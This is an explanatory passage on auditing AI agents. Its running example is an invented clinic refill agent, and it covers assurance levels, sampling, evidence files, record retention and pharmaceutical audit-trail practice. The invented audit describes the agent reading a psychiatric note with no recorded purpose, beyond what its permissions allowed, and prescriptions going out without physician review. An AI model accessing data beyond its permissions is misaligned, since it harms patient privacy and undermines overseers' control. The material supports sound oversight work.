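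Managers usually have to state in writing what the auditor will test. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity issues affecting health benefit plans* (2022) lists a written assertion by management among the components of one common type of SOC report. At the clinic, the medical director would sign a statement that physicians had followed the review rule for all six months, and the auditor would test that statement. The auditor must be independent, so neither the vendor that built the agent nor the physician who reviews the refills can do the audit.

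AuditXYZ's *ISAE 3000* explains the two levels of assurance an auditor's conclusion can have under that standard. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, for example that physicians reviewed every escalated case. Limited assurance is lower, and the auditor writes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise, which a patient could easily mistake for reasonable assurance.

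### Did the control work all year?

A control is a step meant to prevent or catch errors, such as the physician's review of escalated cases. The auditor tests its design by asking whether it could work, for example whether the software holds the prescription until the physician decides, and who covers for her when she is on leave. The auditor also tests its operation by checking whether the right person carried it out every time during the audit period.

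A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of an organisation's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the design of the AI evaluation organisation's controls on 1 August 2025. QuesTek's Type 2 report covers design and operation from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024, so it gives no evidence about how the controls worked after that.

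The clinic's control could fail in either respect. Suppose the rule is sound, but a receptionist clears the queue while the physician is on holiday in August. Every case would have a recorded decision, but the control would not have operated. A 2006 paragraph in a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, directs them to check that whoever performs a control has the authority and qualifications to do it effectively. Or suppose the physician carefully reads every escalated case, but the agent escalates only when the interaction checker reports a problem. The clinic could truthfully report that she had reviewed 100% of escalated cases, even though the refill with the missed diuretic would never have reached her.

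Auditors need more evidence than staff saying they followed the rule. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for accountants, recommends inspecting records, observing the work, analysing exceptions and reperformance, in which the auditor repeats the check. Reperformance can greatly change the findings, as when New York State's auditors found 17 possible violations among companies where the city had found one.

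### An audit of 25 decisions

Suppose the clinic handled 12,000 refills in the six months, and its register lists 600 that the agent escalated. The auditor's three criteria are that a physician reviews every escalated case before the prescription goes out, that each trace contains all the fields the clinic's logging rule requires, and that each read of patient data has a recorded purpose that justifies it. She draws 25 of the 600 cases at random, a common sample size for a control that operates many times a day.

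For each case, the auditor uses the run identifier to find the trace and checks its fields. She opens the review record to see who decided, when, and what was on the screen, and confirms that the physician was licensed on that date. Then she looks up the agent's reads in the access log and compares the prescription with the pharmacy's copy. Three of the 25 cases have a problem.

One trace, from 14 May, lacks the prompt version. The clinic's change records show that staff replaced prompt 11 with prompt 12 that day, so the auditor can't tell which instructions the agent had or whether it followed them. The gap doesn't affect her conclusion about physician review, because the physician saw the case and decided it in time. She has software search all 12,000 traces for the same gap. If it affects only runs from that afternoon, she can report a fault on one day. If the gaps are scattered over six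 months, she can't rely on the logs to show which instructions were in force.

In another case, the approval came after the action. The agent escalated the refill at 10:02, the prescription went out at 14:02, and the physician approved it at 16:47. The auditor first rules out a clock error by checking when the pharmacy received the prescription. She then compares the sending and approval times for all 600 cases and finds 22 late approvals. The cause is a setting that sends the prescription if nobody answers within four hours. The system should have passed the request to another physician instead.

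The last problem is that the agent opened a psychiatric note while handling a request for blood-pressure tablets. The access log lists no purpose for this read, and the clinic's permission rule should have blocked it. The auditor reports it to the privacy officer at once because it may be a breach with its own legal deadlines. The read doesn't affect her findings on whether physicians reviewed escalated cases, but she can no longer conclude that every read had a proper purpose.

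So far she has checked only cases that the clinic chose to list. She therefore also checks the logs against the register. The agent's log contains 618 escalated runs, 18 more than the register. Nobody had opened those 18 requests within four hours, so the same setting sent the prescriptions. The register lists only cases that a physician has opened, so no sample from it could have revealed these 18. The log may also be incomplete, so she takes prescriptions from the pharmacy's records and looks for the run behind each one.

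Physicians therefore reviewed 578 of the 618 escalated cases in time, or 94%. An auditor can "qualify" her conclusion, meaning it holds apart from a described exception. Here she would more likely conclude that the clinic did not meet the criterion, because the criterion covers every case and the failure was built into the software. She should report on each criterion separately, because a total such as "22 of 25 cases passed" would not distinguish a missing field from a prescription that no physician had approved in time.

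She was also somewhat lucky, because a sample of 25 had only about a 61% chance of including at least one of the 22 late approvals. Even 25 clean cases would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%. Where possible, software should compare timestamps or lists for the whole period, leaving the sample for checks that require judgement.

Nian and colleagues point out that a log with no entry for a phase of a run doesn't show whether the phase never happened or happened without being recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. These would let the auditor distinguish a review that the physician never opened from one that she opened but the software failed to save.

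### The evidence file

The clinic should keep one indexed file that leads an auditor to everything she needs:

| Item | What it should contain for the refill agent |
|---|---|
| System inventory | Each agent, model, tool and supplier, with its owner, permitted uses and excluded uses |
| Risk assessment | Each action the agent can take, the harm from an error, and who accepted the remaining risk |
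| Review plan | Which cases a person reads, when, and why the clinic chose that share |
| Reviewer qualifications | Licences with dates, training, and results on planted errors |
| Sampling records | The full list of cases, the method of selection, and any case that staff replaced |
| Overrides | The agent's decision, the physician's decision, and her reason |
| Incidents | What happened, which patients it affected, and what the clinic changed |
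| Changes | Model, prompt, tool and permission changes, with approvals and test results |
| Access logs | Reads by agents and people, with purposes and run identifiers |

An employer's file would also hold the job criteria in force for each vacancy, the comparisons between groups of applicants, and the sample of rejections that recruiters re-read.

The reasons behind the review plan are easy to leave out, but without them an auditor who confirms that a physician read one trace in 20 can't judge whether that rate was sensible. The change records should include emergency fixes and partial releases, which Ojewale and colleagues list among the facts a bank would need to investigate bad mortgage advice from its chatbot.

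A risk assessment written the week before the audit shows little about how the clinic chose its controls a year earlier. Logs that staff can edit are weak evidence too, so the clinic should use a tamper-evident log. The auditor will also want evidence from outside the clinic, such as the pharmacy's records.

### A timed retrieval drill

The clinic can test the file before an auditor does. Someone outside the refill team picks a decision from several months ago and times the team as it produces the trace, the model and prompt versions, the approval for using those versions, the physician's review and the access log entries. An outsider then tries to explain the decision from these records without help. The clinic writes down how long each item took, what was missing, and whether only one employee knew where to look.

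The cases should be awkward, such as a run from a model version the clinic has retired, a request the agent escalated, and a decision for which a supplier holds part of the log. Suppose the team finds the trace in four minutes and the physician's review in ten, but the company that runs the drug checker takes nine days to send its records. The clinic would then know to change that contract before a patient is harmed and a lawyer asks for the records.

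The format matters as well as the speed. The European Commission's *EU Draft Annex 11*, a proposed revision of the rules for computer systems in medicine manufacturing, would require companies to be able to obtain complete electronic copies that people can search and sort. Flat, locked files would not be acceptable, so a 4,000-page PDF of the refill log would fail. Nian and colleagues also suggest measuring the time from a violation until someone establishes that it occurred. In the invented audit, the first late prescription might have gone out in April, and nobody knew until after September.

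### How long to keep the records

Retention rules differ by place and by type of record:

| Record | Minimum period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs of high-risk AI | Six months, in most cases | EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 |
| Providers' technical documentation for high-risk AI | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | EU AI Act, Article 18 |
| Job applications and data from automated decisions | Four years | California's employment regulations, section 11013 |
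| Records of automated decisions | Three years | Colorado's SB 26-189, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Security policies, and actions that the rule requires organisations to document | Six years from creation or last use | HIPAA Security Rule, section 164.316 |

The HIPAA period does not clearly cover raw access logs, though an organisation may choose to keep them that long. The AI Act's six months is shorter than many audit periods. A European clinic that deleted its logs after six months would have none for the first half of a year-long audit period.

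Keeping every trace indefinitely is a poor solution because traces contain medical data. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and people can ask for erasure. That right has exceptions, including for legal duties and legal claims, but the chance that an auditor might someday want the data is a weak reason to keep 2,000 patients' letters a month.

The clinic can keep different parts of a trace for different lengths of time. It might delete the full text once that year's audit is finished and keep the run identifier, times, versions, decisions and reviewer for longer. If the patient's file already holds a letter, the trace could point to the exact version instead of storing another copy. After the full text is deleted, an auditor could still confirm that a physician had reviewed the refill, but not whether the refill was right, so any check of the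 decisions themselves has to happen before the deletion. The clinic should log each deletion and suspend deletion for any case in dispute.

### What drug factories already do

Medicine manufacturers have long kept audit trails that are too big to read in full. These logs record who created, changed or deleted data, and when. They matter because a falsified test result could let a contaminated batch reach patients. ECA Academy's *Audit Trail Review required before Each Batch Release?* quotes the EU's current Annex 11, which requires audit trails to be "regularly reviewed".

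The European Commission's July 2025 draft revision is more specific and would require each company to have a written procedure that sets out who reviews the audit trail, what they look at and when. People could not review work they are directly involved in. The draft says that reading every entry may not be effective and calls for targeted, risk-based review. The company should complete that review before it releases a batch, unless it can justify the risk of finding a problem later. GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP guide* lists the amendment for the last quarter of 2026.

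The UK medicines regulator, MHRA, takes a similar approach. Its *GXP Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) lets reviewers leave out logins and keystrokes and use exception reports, in which a validated search tool picks out entries that the company has defined in advance as abnormal. The reviewer must sign and date a statement of whether they found any issues. In *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), MHRA explains that it does not expect routine forensic checking.

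The US FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) recommends that whoever reviews a record also review the audit trail of changes to it, just as often. Where the rules set no frequency, the company chooses one based on a risk assessment. The FDA adds that the company's approach should ensure that "the reliability of the review is proven", which most organisations cannot show for people who check an agent.

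Much of this would work for agents. The clinic could treat each prescription as a batch of one and complete the important checks before sending it. An employer could have recruiters re-read a sample of rejections before the emails go out. The FDA also prohibits "testing into compliance", in which a laboratory repeats a test until it passes, and requires companies to keep the failed results. An agent may decide differently each time, so staff could resubmit a refused refill request until the agent approves it. The clinic should keep a record of every run and have software flag repeats.

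Exception reports need more adaptation. A factory's audit trail mainly shows people changing data, so a search for altered values finds many of the problems. Nobody altered any data in the refill with the missed diuretic, so the clinic's report would have to compare content, for example by flagging any drug that appears in a recent letter but not in the interaction check.

Regulators are also more cautious about AI in factories than this model might suggest. A draft Annex 22 on AI, published with the Annex 11 revision, would bar large language models from critical manufacturing uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would therefore rule out a factory agent with as much influence on patient safety as the refill agent. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's column from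 November 2026, reports that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that the text was still a draft.

Two ideas in the draft would still help a clinic. If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's performance as it would for any other manual task. A model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to measure that process first. Utah's pilot has no baseline measurement for ordinary renewals.

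### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrective action. Certification bodies check organisations against it and usually issue certificates for three years, with yearly visits in between. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including their auditors' competence.

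A certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for AI risks and follows a process for dealing with them. It doesn't show that a particular refill was safe or that the physician notices errors. The standard lists event logging as a control, but each organisation uses its own risk assessment to decide which controls apply and must justify any it leaves out. A buyer should ask for the vendor's list of applicable controls and the certificate's scope, because the vendor could have certified its head office's processes and left out the refill agent.

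Companies are agreeing to audits before the criteria are settled. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Banks have a similar gap. Ren and colleagues note that US guidance on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, does not cover AI agents.

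### Do audits reward paperwork?

Critics of audits object that organisations learn to produce good records instead of good decisions. There is evidence of this in medicine manufacturing, where the law firm Alston & Bird (2018) describes a growing number of FDA warning letters about unreliable data since 2014. Inspectors found batch records signed by people who had not done the review, and records of activities that never took place. Some companies had disabled their audit trails. A physician who approves refills without reading them would produce similar records with much less effort, just by clicking.

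Those warning letters also show that inspectors can catch false records, but a poor process with accurate records is harder to catch. The consultant in Pharmaceutical Online describes a manufacturer whose AI tool rated how serious production problems were. Each rating looked plausible and staff approved it, so an auditor who checked only for approvals would have passed every case. Reviewers had to compare several months of ratings by site before they noticed that none of one site's problems had been rated high-risk. That site did packaging, but the developers had trained the model on data from a sterile manufacturing site.

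The best reply is to include outcomes in the audit criteria. The auditor could have two clinicians judge 60 completed refills blind, using the patients' full medical records. She could also test whether physicians catch a set share of planted errors, and compare results by drug, site and month. The clinic has to agree to these checks before the audit begins, because she can't test anything beyond signatures if the criteria mention nothing else.

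Checking outcomes takes more time: if the two clinicians each spend half an hour on every refill, 60 refills will take them 60 hours in total. That sample is also too small to rule out rare errors. There is little research on whether such audits make agents safer, and Ren and colleagues found that almost none of the work on trading agents addresses audit. Still, a clinic that already pays an auditor to confirm 600 signatures could reasonably spend some of that money on checking whether the patients should have received the tablets.
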